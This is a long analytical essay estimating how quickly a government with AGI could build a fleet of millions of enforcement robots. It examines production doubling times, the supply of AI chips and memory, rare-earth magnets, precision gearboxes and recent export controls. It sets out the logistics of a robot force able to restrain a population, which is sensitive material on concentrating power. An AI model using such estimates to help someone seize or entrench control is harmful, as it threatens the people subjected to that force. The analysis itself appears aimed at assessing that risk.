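g = a × e^(−g × d)

If a factory takes six months to build, its materials sit idle for about three months on average, because builders install some at the start and some just before it opens. With a three-month delay and *a* equal to 2, the economy doubles in 5.9 months. Making the machines five times as productive would shorten this only to 2.2 months. To double every 18 days, factories would have to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves in less than a day. Kokotajlo's superintelligence could avoid some of the delay by refitting car factories, but only until it had refitted them all.

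### Why the first doubling of the economy is slow

No country today has the mix of industries that Binder's fastest growth requires. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of American output but 17 percent in his fastest-growing economy, and construction would have to rise from about 5 percent to nearly 20 percent. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how long the change would take. The model determines which of 71 industries to expand at every moment, while people go on consuming as much as they do now.

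Binder uses energy output to track the size of the economy because every industry needs energy. If factories keep their present hours, energy output doubles in 4.3 years, or 4.1 if labour is free. If they run around the clock, it doubles in 2.4 years. These figures assume that a new plant starts work as soon as somebody pays for it. Realistic construction delays lengthen the fastest case to about four years.

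Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country now makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth needs. Energy is slower because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, since people still need most of what these produce, and much of the rest is housing. By the time energy has doubled once, the country mostly has the right mix of industries. The second doubling takes about two years.

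Robots multiply much faster than energy does. If factories run around the clock, robots in the same model go from almost none to 20 million by about the fourth year, although Binder notes that the first robot factories would add some delay. At his price of $30,000 each, 20 million robots would cost $600 billion, about 1 percent of the model's starting $50 trillion of fixed assets. A fleet of 3 million would cost $90 billion.

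To make 20 million robots in four years, starting from 200,000 a year, factories would have to double their output every seven months. Robot makers could grow this fast, outpacing the wider economy, because they would start small and could outbid other companies for steel, machine tools and workers. Once robots were a larger part of the economy, growth in the rest of the economy would limit their production, and in the model the number of robots eventually doubles about once a year. The model has no separate limits for advanced chips or precision gearboxes, so a shortage of either could slow production much earlier than it projects.

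A simpler model in the same post shows how little the size of the initial investment matters. Investors put a fixed share of national output, *s*, into a robot economy every year, and the robot economy reinvests everything it makes. If it grows at rate *g* and needs *v* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, it matches the existing economy after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × v / s)

Binder assumes that investors could realistically put in at most 13 percent of national output, because the United States now spends that share on physical capital. At that level, total output doubles in about five years. Investing 130 times less, or 0.1 percent, lengthens this only to about twelve years. Halving the investment adds at most one doubling time to the wait, as halving starting output does in the build-up formula, while halving the growth rate causes a much longer delay. A country with a small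 but fast-growing robot industry can therefore soon overtake one with a large but slow-growing industry.

### A range for T

The estimates differ partly because different things are doubling. T refers to yearly robot output, which only some of them measure.

| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 to 2025 trend | Humanoid output | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2022 to 2025 trend | Quadruped output | 10 months |
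| Epoch AI, after a demand shock | Quadruped output | 5 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, after a demand shock | Output of arms, wheeled robots and drones | 10 to 16 months |
| *The industrial explosion* | Stock of robots and other machines | About a year, or a few years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, present methods | Whole economy | About a year |
| Binder, changed methods | Whole economy | 4 to 8 months |
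| Binder, half of output reinvested | Whole economy | 20 months |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, first doubling | Energy output | 2.4 to 4.3 years before delays |

A reasonable range for T after AGI is five months to two years, with one year as the central estimate. Most of the figures that measure robot output directly suggest less than a year. But Epoch's figures cover the whole world's production, and a single government may not be able to buy parts from everyone else. Binder's model also assumes a planner who always expands the right industry. A robot that can restrain people will also be harder to make than a cheap quadruped.

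American tank and rubber production doubled about every five months in the Second World War, which is near the fast end of Binder's estimate with changed methods. Output of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took roughly two years to double when many people wanted them but no government had ordered factories to convert. A doubling time longer than two years would be plausible if nobody urgently wanted the robots, but a ruler building an army would.

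Starting from 200,000 robots a year, building a fleet of 3 million takes two years if output doubles every five months, 3.5 years if it doubles every year, and 5.3 years if it doubles every two years. Superintelligence could justify assuming a doubling time of two or three months if it both changed production methods and learned much more from each robot. Even then, output would take at least three times as long to double as Kokotajlo supposed.

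## Would computer chips run short?

Robot output can double every year only if suppliers keep up, and chipmakers are already struggling to meet demand. AI companies buy advanced chips as fast as factories can make them, and their orders have left too little memory for phones and laptops. The AGI that designed a ruler's robots would also compete with them for chips.

### Chips in the body and chips in the data centre

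Small chips in a robot's joints drive its motors, and a central computer turns camera images into movements many times a second. This computer has to be on board, because a robot losing its balance can't wait for a reply over a mobile network. Slower decisions, such as which flat to search next, can come from a larger model in a data centre.

Jetson Thor is a current robot computer made by Nvidia, whose chips also fill most AI data centres. Its top module, the T5000, launched in 2025 at $2,999, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available*. The developer kit, which engineers use to build and test software, cost $3,499 at launch. By August 2026, Nvidia's *Jetson Thor Developer Kit* page listed it at $5,499.

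Nvidia rates the T5000 at 2,070 teraFLOP/s, or about two petaFLOP/s (2 × 10^15 arithmetic operations a second). That rating assumes very coarse 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros. *NVIDIA Tells Resellers to Open Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit Orders* reports that Nvidia first announced up to 800 teraFLOP/s, using more precise 8-bit numbers.

Memory speed often matters more than either figure. A typical language model has to read all its parameters from memory for each word or action it produces, so

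time per step = size of the model ÷ memory speed

The T5000 reads 273 gigabytes a second from memory. A model with 4 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, takes up 2 gigabytes and could run more than 100 times a second. One with 100 billion parameters would take up 50 gigabytes and run about five times a second, which is fast enough to plan a search but too slow to control the hands. Nvidia plans to sell a smaller module, the T3000, from early 2027. It has less than half the T5000's rated computing power but the same memory speed, and Nvidia expects it to run AI models about as well.

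### Working without a network

To keep working when somebody jams its link, a security robot would have to recognise people, understand speech, plan a search and decide when to use force, all on a computer that draws at most 130 watts. It would also have to store its maps and orders on board, and these would go out of date while the link was down.

Putting the data-centre hardware inside the robot isn't a practical alternative. By Binder's figures, an eight-chip server draws about 12 kilowatts and could direct 30 robots, or 400 watts per robot. Todd puts Optimus's total power draw at about 300 watts, so adding 400 would cut a four-hour battery life to under two hours.

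Robot makers are therefore trying to shrink the models. Nvidia has released one with 4 billion parameters that runs entirely on Thor. Nobody knows whether a model that small could handle an arrest. A simpler option is a robot that only stays upright, keeps guarding its door and waits when it loses its link. That might be enough at a guard post, but not during a struggle.

Equipping 3 million robots with T5000 modules would cost about $9 billion at the launch price. At 800 teraFLOP/s each, the modules would have roughly the computing power of 640,000 data-centre chips. The simpler electronics are less of a concern. Epoch AI calculates that the current world supply of motion controllers, which coordinate the joints, could equip 3.75 million humanoids a year. In the example with a one-year doubling time, output is about 2.3 million robots a year when the fleet is complete.

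### How many data-centre chips would the fleet need?

Nobody has measured how much computing a robot police officer needs, so Binder starts from a 2020 estimate for the human brain by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the neuroscience. Carlsmith's main method was to count the signals passed on by synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain's synapses pass on perhaps 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second, and imitating each signal might take 1 to 100 operations, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Binder takes the middle of that range, 10^15 operations a second, or one petaFLOP/s.

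He also assumes that an eight-chip server delivers about 30 petaFLOP/s. If every robot needed a human-equivalent mind all day, then

3 million robots × 1 petaFLOP/s ÷ 30 petaFLOP/s per server = 100,000 servers, or 800,000 chips

Binder estimates that a server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and networking. The last column of the table is based on an estimated world output of 33 million chips in 2026.

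| Computing per robot | Chips | Cost | Server power | Share of 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 petaFLOP/s | 8,000 | $425 million | 12 megawatts | 0.02% |
| 1 petaFLOP/s | 800,000 | $43 billion | 1.2 gigawatts | 2.4% |
| 100 petaFLOP/s | 80 million | $4.3 trillion | 120 gigawatts | 240% |

The estimate of 33 million is in H100-equivalents. This unit, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, expresses each chip's computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 65.5 percent of the main makers' total, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, so the total was about 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that newly added computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that pace, the main makers would ship about 33 million H100-equivalents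 in 2026 and reach a rate of about 50 million a year by the end of December.

The chips in the middle row therefore equal about nine days of world output. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped the same number of AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, and those chips were more than twice as powerful as H100s. The chips in the bottom row would take almost two and a half years of world output at the 2026 rate. Their servers would use about a quarter as much electricity as the United States uses now.

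These figures could be too low by a factor of two, because Binder's 30 petaFLOP/s seems to include the shortcut that skips zeros, and H100s run only about half as fast without it. The middle row would then rise to 1.6 million chips and the bottom row to 160 million. The figures could also be too high, because they are based on every robot running all the time. If 30 percent of the fleet were charging or under repair at any time, the number of chips needed would fall by almost a third.

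A larger uncertainty is that the first AGI could need far more computing than an estimate based on the brain suggests, since such an estimate shows what well-designed software might achieve. That inefficiency may not last. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the computing needed fell as fast, a hundredfold excess would disappear in under two years.

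### Could chipmaking hold back everything else?

Binder's growth model treats chips as one cost among many, but a commenter on his first post suspected they were the main bottleneck. The commenter thought doubling the output of cutting-edge chips every year would be tricky with current technology, and that the difficulty could limit how fast all other physical capital doubled.

Binder replied that his post was about an economy that already had the right mix of industries, not about how quickly today's economy could reach that mix. In such an economy, chips are a small share of the capital even on pessimistic assumptions about cost. If chip plants take a long time to build, the economy can compensate by building more of them.

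The commenter wasn't persuaded that money could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that the shortage might come at the fourth doubling rather than the first. Binder was sceptical but admitted he hadn't investigated in detail, and that a larger sector in his data could hide a chip bottleneck. He also said that if AI needed a thousand times more computing than he assumed, growth could slow a great deal, though probably not for long.

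Another comment in the thread distinguished the most advanced chips from older kinds, which would be much easier to make in large numbers. Older chips would be fine for motors and sensors. They could also run large models in a data centre, though they would use more electricity. They are a poor choice for a robot's main onboard computer because they use more power per operation and the robot runs on a battery.

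The commenter's argument is stronger for a whole economy than for a robot army. An economy that doubles four times may need sixteen times as many chips, but an army of 3 million robots needs a fixed number. Existing plants could make that many in days, on Binder's middle estimate. The dispute matters for the army mainly if each robot needs roughly a hundred times more computing than in that estimate.

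### Building another chip plant

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. That took about three and a half years, compared with six to nine months for a robot factory in China. Designing a new chip takes a year or longer, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, though a government could skip this step by using an existing design.

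One large plant could make the chips for a great many robots. Chipmakers print chips on silicon discs called wafers, which are 30 centimetres across and have room for about 60 chips the size of an H100. If 45 of those 60 work, 800,000 chips take about 18,000 wafers, which a plant that processes 50,000 a month could finish in less than two weeks. Making 80 million chips would take the same plant three years.

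Equipping more plants is slow partly because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. It ships a few dozen a year, and its suppliers would have to expand before it could ship many more. AGI might help chipmakers find faults and raise the share of chips that work, which would increase output from existing plants sooner than a new plant could open.

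Much of the industry already expects to wait for more capacity. In *What if we run out of capacity?*, the investor Tunguz quotes Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, as seeing "no relief until 2028". The blogger Alderson, in *Is the AI compute crunch here?*, expects large amounts of new capacity that year.

### What if Taiwan stopped exporting?

A war over Taiwan would threaten every country's supply of advanced chips. Bloomberg Economics didn't think war was imminent, but it estimated that a conflict between the United States and China would cost the world economy $10.6 trillion in the first year, partly because chips would become so scarce (Insurance Journal, 2026).

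Which side would lose more is less clear. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to disruptions in the chip supply at 2.7 times that of the United States. That estimate covers the whole economy, including the many products that contain chips. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* looks only at chip production and argues that China's own plants would probably keep running unless they were bombed.

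The computers inside the robots would be a bigger problem for a robot army than the chips in data centres. Data-centre chips that a country had already installed would keep working, but each new robot would need a new computer. The government could use simpler chips made in older plants at home and do more of the computing in data centres, but the robots would then be easier to jam because they would rely more on outside communications.

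### Export controls in late 2026

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a new rule extended the restrictions on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main changes. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. The rule also makes it harder for unapproved chip designers to have advanced chips manufactured abroad.

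The rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to direct robots from rented computers in, for example, Malaysia, but it won't stop every chip from reaching China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

The controls matter because China has far fewer AI chips than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. If those shares held in 2026, China would gain about 3.3 million H100-equivalents that year. It would need 12 million robots to reach 20 enforcers per 1,000 people. At one petaFLOP/s each, those robots would require 3.2 million H100-equivalents, about a year's supply.

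If China had to rely on its own chips, the wait could be much longer. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi. At that rate, it would take six years to ship 3.2 million, although other Chinese companies also make chips and Huawei would presumably expand production. Chinese robot makers also use American computers inside the robots themselves. UBTech, for example, uses Nvidia's older Jetson Orin, so a ban on robot computers would force it to redesign its robots.

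### The memory shortage

Robot computers and data-centre chips both need memory, which is already scarce. The market researcher IDC says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available capacity. IDC expects shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent in 2026, and to fall again in 2027 (reported by Android Authority in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, December 2026).

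The shortage has probably contributed to the higher price of Nvidia's developer kit. In 2025 the price of one common type of memory rose from $110 to $415 in seven months, according to Alderson. Nvidia recommends the T3000, which has 32 gigabytes of memory compared with the T5000's 128, partly to save money while memory is expensive. Nvidia also reports that the robot makers UBTech and Agile Robots cut their software's memory use by up to 15 gigabytes, enough to switch to a module with half as much memory.

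A robot army would add little to this demand. Three million robots with 128 gigabytes of memory each would need as much memory as 48 million phones with 8 gigabytes each, and the world makes over a billion phones a year. With 32 gigabytes each, the robots would need as much as 12 million phones. A government could get this memory by paying more than phone makers, so the shortage would raise the cost of the army without delaying it much.

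### Could a government divert existing chips?

The American government could probably take the data-centre chips it needed from companies that already own them. In July 2026 the largest AI data centres had the computing power of about 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the world's total (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). That puts the world's total at the equivalent of about 44 million H100s. If the American share were 72 percent, it would be about 32 million, and directing 3 million robots would use 2.5 percent of it.

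A few orders to large companies would secure enough chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. That is twice what the fleet would need.

The companies and their customers would notice even a small diversion, because chips are rarely idle. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A larger diversion would hurt the ruler too, by taking chips from the AI that designs the robots and runs the factories. If each robot needed 100 petaFLOP/s, all the AI chips in the United States together could direct only about 1.2 million robots, with none left for other work.

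Data-centre chips are too large and use too much power to go into robot bodies. Chips made for cars would suit them better. Nvidia sells a version of Thor for automated vehicles, and a government that converted car factories to make robots could also take over the carmakers' chip orders.

### How long would a shortage delay the fleet?

Suppose a government buys 10 percent of the world's new chips instead of seizing any, starting on the day AGI arrives. The table assumes that world output starts at 50 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly the rate at the end of 2026.

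| Chips needed | Growth of world chip output | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 2.5-fold a year | 2 months |
| 80 million | 2.5-fold a year | 3 years |
| 80 million | Doubles every two years | 5.4 years |
| 80 million | None | 16 years |

This wait runs alongside the design work, the factory building and the build-up, which together take 5.3 years in the central example. Chips would therefore cause almost no delay in the first three rows. In the last row they would delay the full fleet by more than ten years, but only if AGI were very inefficient and the chip industry also stopped growing, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan.

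Chips are a greater obstacle to the fastest forecasts. Kokotajlo's superintelligence settings produce 3 million robots in a little over nine months. The world would produce about 54 million H100-equivalents in nine months, and if each robot needed 100 petaFLOP/s, even all of those chips wouldn't be enough. A superintelligence might well write more efficient software, which would help more than any chip plant it could build in that time.

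The United States would most plausibly face a delay of zero to six months, mainly to secure enough computers for the robot bodies. China might wait a year or two longer if export controls held and it wanted 12 million robots. Either government could shorten the wait by giving each robot less computing power, but the robots would make more mistakes.

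## Would rare earths or precision parts run short?

A robot's body needs strong magnets for its motors and precise gearboxes for its joints. Gearbox makers can't yet supply even a million humanoids a year, and most of the magnets come from China. For a country on bad terms with China, the magnets could be harder to get than the chips.

### Why robot joints use rare-earth magnets

An electric motor turns because the current in its coils pushes against a magnetic field. With a stronger magnet, the same current produces more turning force, so engineers can use a smaller, lighter motor. Weight matters because a robot has to carry its own motors. Extra weight in the hand requires stronger motors at the elbow and shoulder, which drain the battery faster.

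Robot makers therefore mostly use neodymium-iron-boron magnets, the strongest kind on the market. Iron makes up most of their weight, and just over a quarter is neodymium and praseodymium, two light rare earths essential to the magnet's strength. Magnets weaken as they get hot, and a hard-working joint gets very hot, so manufacturers replace some of the light rare earths with heavy ones, dysprosium or terbium. These usually make up less than 5 percent of the magnet, but they are scarcer in nature and much harder to buy outside China.

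Alden's *The robot boom has a magnet problem* reports that published estimates of the magnets in one humanoid range from 2 to 4.5 kg. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* gives 2 to 4 kg, spread over more than 40 motors. Quadrupeds have attracted much less attention, but by Epoch AI's figures, one needs a little under half as many motors as a humanoid, which would suggest 1 to 2 kg of magnets. Most quadrupeds are also smaller, so 1 kg is probably closer.

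Alden also estimates how much of each element a humanoid contains. Robot makers don't disclose which grade of magnet they use, so he infers it from the temperatures that motors sold for robot joints can withstand. He also assumes that manufacturers use a technique that halves the dysprosium. On these assumptions, a humanoid with 3.25 kg of magnets, the middle of the published range, contains about 920 grams of light rare earths and 57 grams of dysprosium. If the joints ran hot or cool enough to call for magnets one grade higher or lower, the amount of dysprosium could change by up to half.

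### How much of the world's output would a robot army use?

World magnet output can be worked out from a calculation in Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets*. The consultancy was checking Elon Musk's forecast of 10 billion humanoids by 2040, and found that they would use 186 times the magnets the world makes in a year. Adamas Intelligence elsewhere puts an advanced humanoid at about 4 kg of magnets, so

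10 billion × 4 kg ÷ 186 ≈ 215 million kg a year, or 215,000 tonnes

Figures from the International Energy Agency, which Alden cites, suggest that this is about right. Suppliers sold 87,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium in 2024, enough for about 300,000 tonnes of magnets if none were wasted or used in other products, though some is. The agency's figures for the heavy elements come to the equivalent of 4,700 tonnes of dysprosium, counting each kilogram of terbium as 2.5 kg because it protects a magnet that much better.

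| Humanoids a year | Magnets | Share of world magnet output | Share of light rare earths | Share of heavy rare earths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,250 tonnes | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 3 million | 9,750 tonnes | 4.5% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| 30 million | 97,500 tonnes | 45% | 32% | 36% |

At 4.5 kg per robot, the magnet figures would be about 40 percent higher. Chinese producers are expanding, so magnet output has probably grown since Adamas made its calculation, which would lower the figures.

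A fleet of 3 million humanoids would need a small amount of these magnets compared with what other industries already use. Electric cars sold in 2025 contained about 30,000 tonnes of them, by Alden's estimate. Car motors run hotter than a robot's, so their magnets need more of the heavy elements. The cars sold in 2025 used as much of these elements as 26 million humanoids would. Shanghai Metals Market's *March Pr-Nd Drop Likely Due to Weak Demand Outlook* puts the magnets in industrial robots at almost 17,000 tonnes in 2025, enough for 5 million humanoids.

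Physical scarcity would start to matter at tens of millions of robots a year. China would need about 12 million robots to reach 20 enforcers per 1,000 people. If it started at 200,000 a year and doubled output every year, it would be making 8.5 million a year by the time it finished. Robots made at that rate would use about as many magnets as the world's electric cars do now, and a government could get those magnets by making fewer cars. Kokotajlo's billion robots a year would need 15 times the world's present magnet output.

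### China's control of the supply

China mines over 60 percent of the world's rare earths and does 90 percent of the processing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Closing the Strategic Capital Gap*. China also makes roughly 90 percent of finished rare-earth magnets. A government that China refuses to supply could run short even if the world had plenty.

In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began requiring exporters to get a licence for each shipment of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. The requirement also covered finished magnets. Ganglani (2026) writes in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* that the disruption threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

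China's magnet restrictions affected robot makers within weeks. Ferra.ru's *Производство роботов Tesla Optimus замедлилось из-за ограничений Китая* (2025), citing Reuters, reports that Musk told investors the restrictions had affected production of Tesla's Optimus. China wanted an assurance that the magnets had no military use, and Tesla was negotiating for a licence. Licences took from a few weeks to several months. Tesla evidently got magnets from somewhere, since it was making several hundred robots a week by August 2026, but making 400 a week would take little more than a tonne of magnets a week. A ruler ordering thousands of tonnes for a police force could hardly assure China that the magnets had no military use.

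In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, covering five more rare earths, some processing equipment and technology, and goods made abroad with Chinese material. After talks with Washington, it suspended them for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension never covered the licensing rules of April 2025, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes, so exporters still need a licence for dysprosium and terbium.

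The truce hasn't settled much. Days before its extension, American officials were pressing China to deliver rare earths it had already promised (AsiaOne, *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on rare earths.

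Robots have since become part of the dispute. In July 2026 the United States restricted imports of foreign humanoids, and China threatened to retaliate, with rare earths as one source of leverage (Stan, *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban*, 2026). On 30 November China announced that it would require export licences for certain legged robots and related items from 29 December. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the items could serve military purposes such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal (Xinhua, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*, 2026).

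According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026), robots on legs or wheels need a Chinese export licence if they weigh at least 80 kg with the battery, and so do robots built for extreme heat or cold. Unitree's R1, a humanoid under 30 kg, is well below the weight threshold, but a machine strong enough to restrain an adult might not be. The rules also cover integrated joints, which combine a motor with its gears and electronics, and software for controlling and training robots.

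The control on joints could affect Tesla, which is trying to build Optimus with many Chinese parts. Morgan Stanley estimated that the motorised joints for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 from elsewhere. For 3 million robots, the difference would be $108 billion. A rich government could pay that, but the higher price also suggests that there is little capacity outside China.

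None of these controls would slow China's own build-up, because its robot makers buy magnets at home. If magnets ran short, the government could stop exports. A country friendly with China might get licences easily, but it would need China's permission every time it expanded its fleet.

### How quickly could other countries replace Chinese magnets?

Light rare earths would be easier to supply. Companies outside China already refine about 7,800 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium a year, by Alden's count. A fleet of 3 million humanoids would need about 2,800 tonnes over the whole build-up. Mines outside China and Myanmar produce twice as much as those companies can refine, so new refineries could raise output without waiting for new mines.

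Magnet plants take two to three years to build. Neo Performance Materials started building one in Narva, Estonia, in 2023 and opened it in September 2025. Its first phase can make about 2,000 tonnes of magnets a year, enough for about 600,000 humanoids. MP Materials, which runs the only active rare-earth mine in the United States, started building a plant in Texas in 2022 and made its first trial magnets there in January 2025.

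China can slow this down. In June 2026 it restricted exports to ten American organisations, including the magnet developers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. In *China Hits Back*, Shanghai Metals Market considers the move largely symbolic for magnet exports but expects it to delay American rare-earth projects and raise their costs. The controls suspended until January would also restrict some equipment that new refineries use.

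The main weakness is the supply of heavy rare earths, almost all of which come from China or its neighbours. The one significant source outside Asia is the Serra Verde mine in Brazil, which has produced all four magnet elements since 2024 and aims to reach 6,400 tonnes of mixed rare earths a year by the end of 2027. The mixture still has to be separated into individual elements, and Western countries have very little capacity to do that.

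Three million humanoids need only about 170 tonnes of dysprosium, which would fit on about eight trucks and is less than 3 million new electric cars contain. A government that expected to fall out with China could buy it years in advance. Hiding the purchase would be harder, because 170 tonnes is several percent of a year's supply and every Chinese shipment needs a licence.

### Using weaker magnets, or none

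Ferrite magnets, the cheap dark kind found on fridge doors, contain no rare earths. They store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets of the same size, but Alden estimates that a motor built with them would weigh only about 30 percent more for the same turning force. If the motors made up 15 kg of an 80 kg robot, switching them all to ferrite would add 4.5 kg, not counting any reinforcement needed to carry the extra weight. That would shorten the battery life a little and make the robot more dangerous when it fell.

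Ferrite motors are also bulkier, which makes them harder to fit in a finger. But the hands contain only a modest share of a robot's magnets, so a maker could keep rare-earth magnets there and use ferrite in the hips, knees and shoulders.

Some electric cars already use motors without permanent magnets. These motors create their magnetic field with electricity, so they need current even when holding still. This is a minor drawback in a car, which can use its brakes, but a robot guarding a door for hours would drain its battery and heat up its knees and hips. Magnet-free motors might help a robot army more if carmakers adopted them and left the magnets for robots, though Adamas Intelligence notes that these motors would use more copper.

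Engineers can also keep the strong magnets but use fewer of them. With more gearing, a small fast motor can do the work of a large slow one. Western humanoids tend to be built this way and are near the 2 kg end of the range. Chinese makers, who can buy magnets cheaply, often prefer large motors with very little gearing. This brings the total closer to 4.5 kg but saves money on precision gearboxes. A country short of magnets could therefore copy the Western design if it could get the gearboxes.

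### Gearboxes, screws and sensors

Epoch AI calculated how many robots the present supply of each part could support. For each one, it divided the world's yearly output by the number that a robot needs. Factories make about 3 million high-precision planetary gearboxes a year, for example, and a humanoid uses six in joints that bear heavy loads, such as the hips:

3 million gearboxes a year ÷ 6 per robot = 500,000 humanoids a year

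The answer is the same for a second type, the cycloidal gearbox, because the world makes about 2 million a year and each humanoid uses four. Both types are reducers, which trade a motor's speed for force.

| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducer | Gears for heavily loaded joints | 500,000 | 750,000 |
| Cycloidal reducer | Gears for joints such as the elbow | 500,000 | not counted |
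| Strain wave reducer | Compact gears for wrists and fingers | 1 million | 1.5 million |
| Torque sensor | Measures the twisting force in a joint | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| High-resolution encoder | Measures a joint's exact angle | 1.25 million | 2.5 million |
| Planetary roller screw | Turns rotation into a strong straight push | 1.5 million | not counted |
| Ball screw or lead screw | Does the same for lighter loads | 2.5 million | not counted |
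| Servo motor | Moves the joint | 4.5 million | 10 million |

Cameras, bearings, wiring and batteries are much more plentiful. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1 percent of the cameras the world makes.

The ceilings could be too high because they assume that every part goes to robots, leaving none for makers of machine tools and factory arms, who want the same gearboxes. They could also be too low, since public data on these parts are poor and Epoch thinks it has probably underestimated production of screws, sensors and motors.

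The world was making at most 82,000 humanoid robots a year in mid-2026, so robot makers could expand output sixfold before reaching today's ceiling of 500,000 a year. In the example that starts at 200,000 robots a year and doubles every year, output would pass that ceiling after 16 months of building.

Alden denies that precision reducers are a bottleneck for Western robot makers, but this may conflict less with Epoch's ceiling than it seems to. Western makers build at most a few tens of thousands of humanoids a year, far too few to use up the world's supply of gearboxes, while Epoch's ceiling applies to hundreds of thousands. Makers who use large motors with little gearing can also avoid most of the precision reducers in Epoch's count.

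### Hands could triple the number of gearboxes

Epoch's calculation assumes a fairly simple humanoid. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 motorised actuators in each hand, and if other makers copied it, a robot might need three times as many reducers or more. Epoch's baseline comes to 22 reducers per robot, 12 of them strain wave. Tripling the total would add 44. If those were all strain wave gears for the fingers, the ceiling would fall to

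12 million gears a year ÷ 56 per robot ≈ 210,000 humanoids a year

which is about where the build-up is supposed to start. The true ceiling could be lower still, because finger gears are much smaller than the ones most suppliers make now.

Epoch doubts that this will slow the industry much, since warehouses and light manufacturing can manage with simple hands. It also points to Physical Intelligence, whose robot did delicate household jobs with pincer grippers. But nobody has shown that a pincer can search pockets or handcuff a struggling person. A ruler might have to choose between a dexterous robot that factories can't make in large numbers and a simple one that needs people to help with arrests.

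### How far could gearbox output grow?

Precision gearboxes are much easier to make than chips. Their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres, and the factories don't need clean rooms. Japanese companies have long led the business, but Chinese competitors accept lower profits. They also work close to the robot makers they supply, so they can test and change a design quickly.

Epoch AI expects reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, in line with companies' current plans. That would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If a working robot caused a rush of orders, output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million. To grow that much between spring 2026 and the end of 2030, output would have to double every 12 to 17 months.

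Epoch allowed for these limits in its estimates of yearly output at the end of 2030, three years after a rush of orders.

| Robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 20 million | Over 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

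The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million Epoch got from wartime growth rates alone, in large part because of gearboxes. Quadrupeds do better because they are simpler and need fewer small reducers. Drones need none, though propellers could become scarce.

These are world totals, and no single government would get all of them. Still, building a fleet of 3 million simple humanoids requires a peak output of only about 2.3 million a year. If robot output doubled every year, gearbox makers could probably keep up, especially if they started expanding while engineers were still finishing the robot. If it doubled every five months, it would rise from 200,000 to a million a year in less than twelve months, and the supply of gearboxes would probably limit it.

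### Have shortages ever stopped growth?

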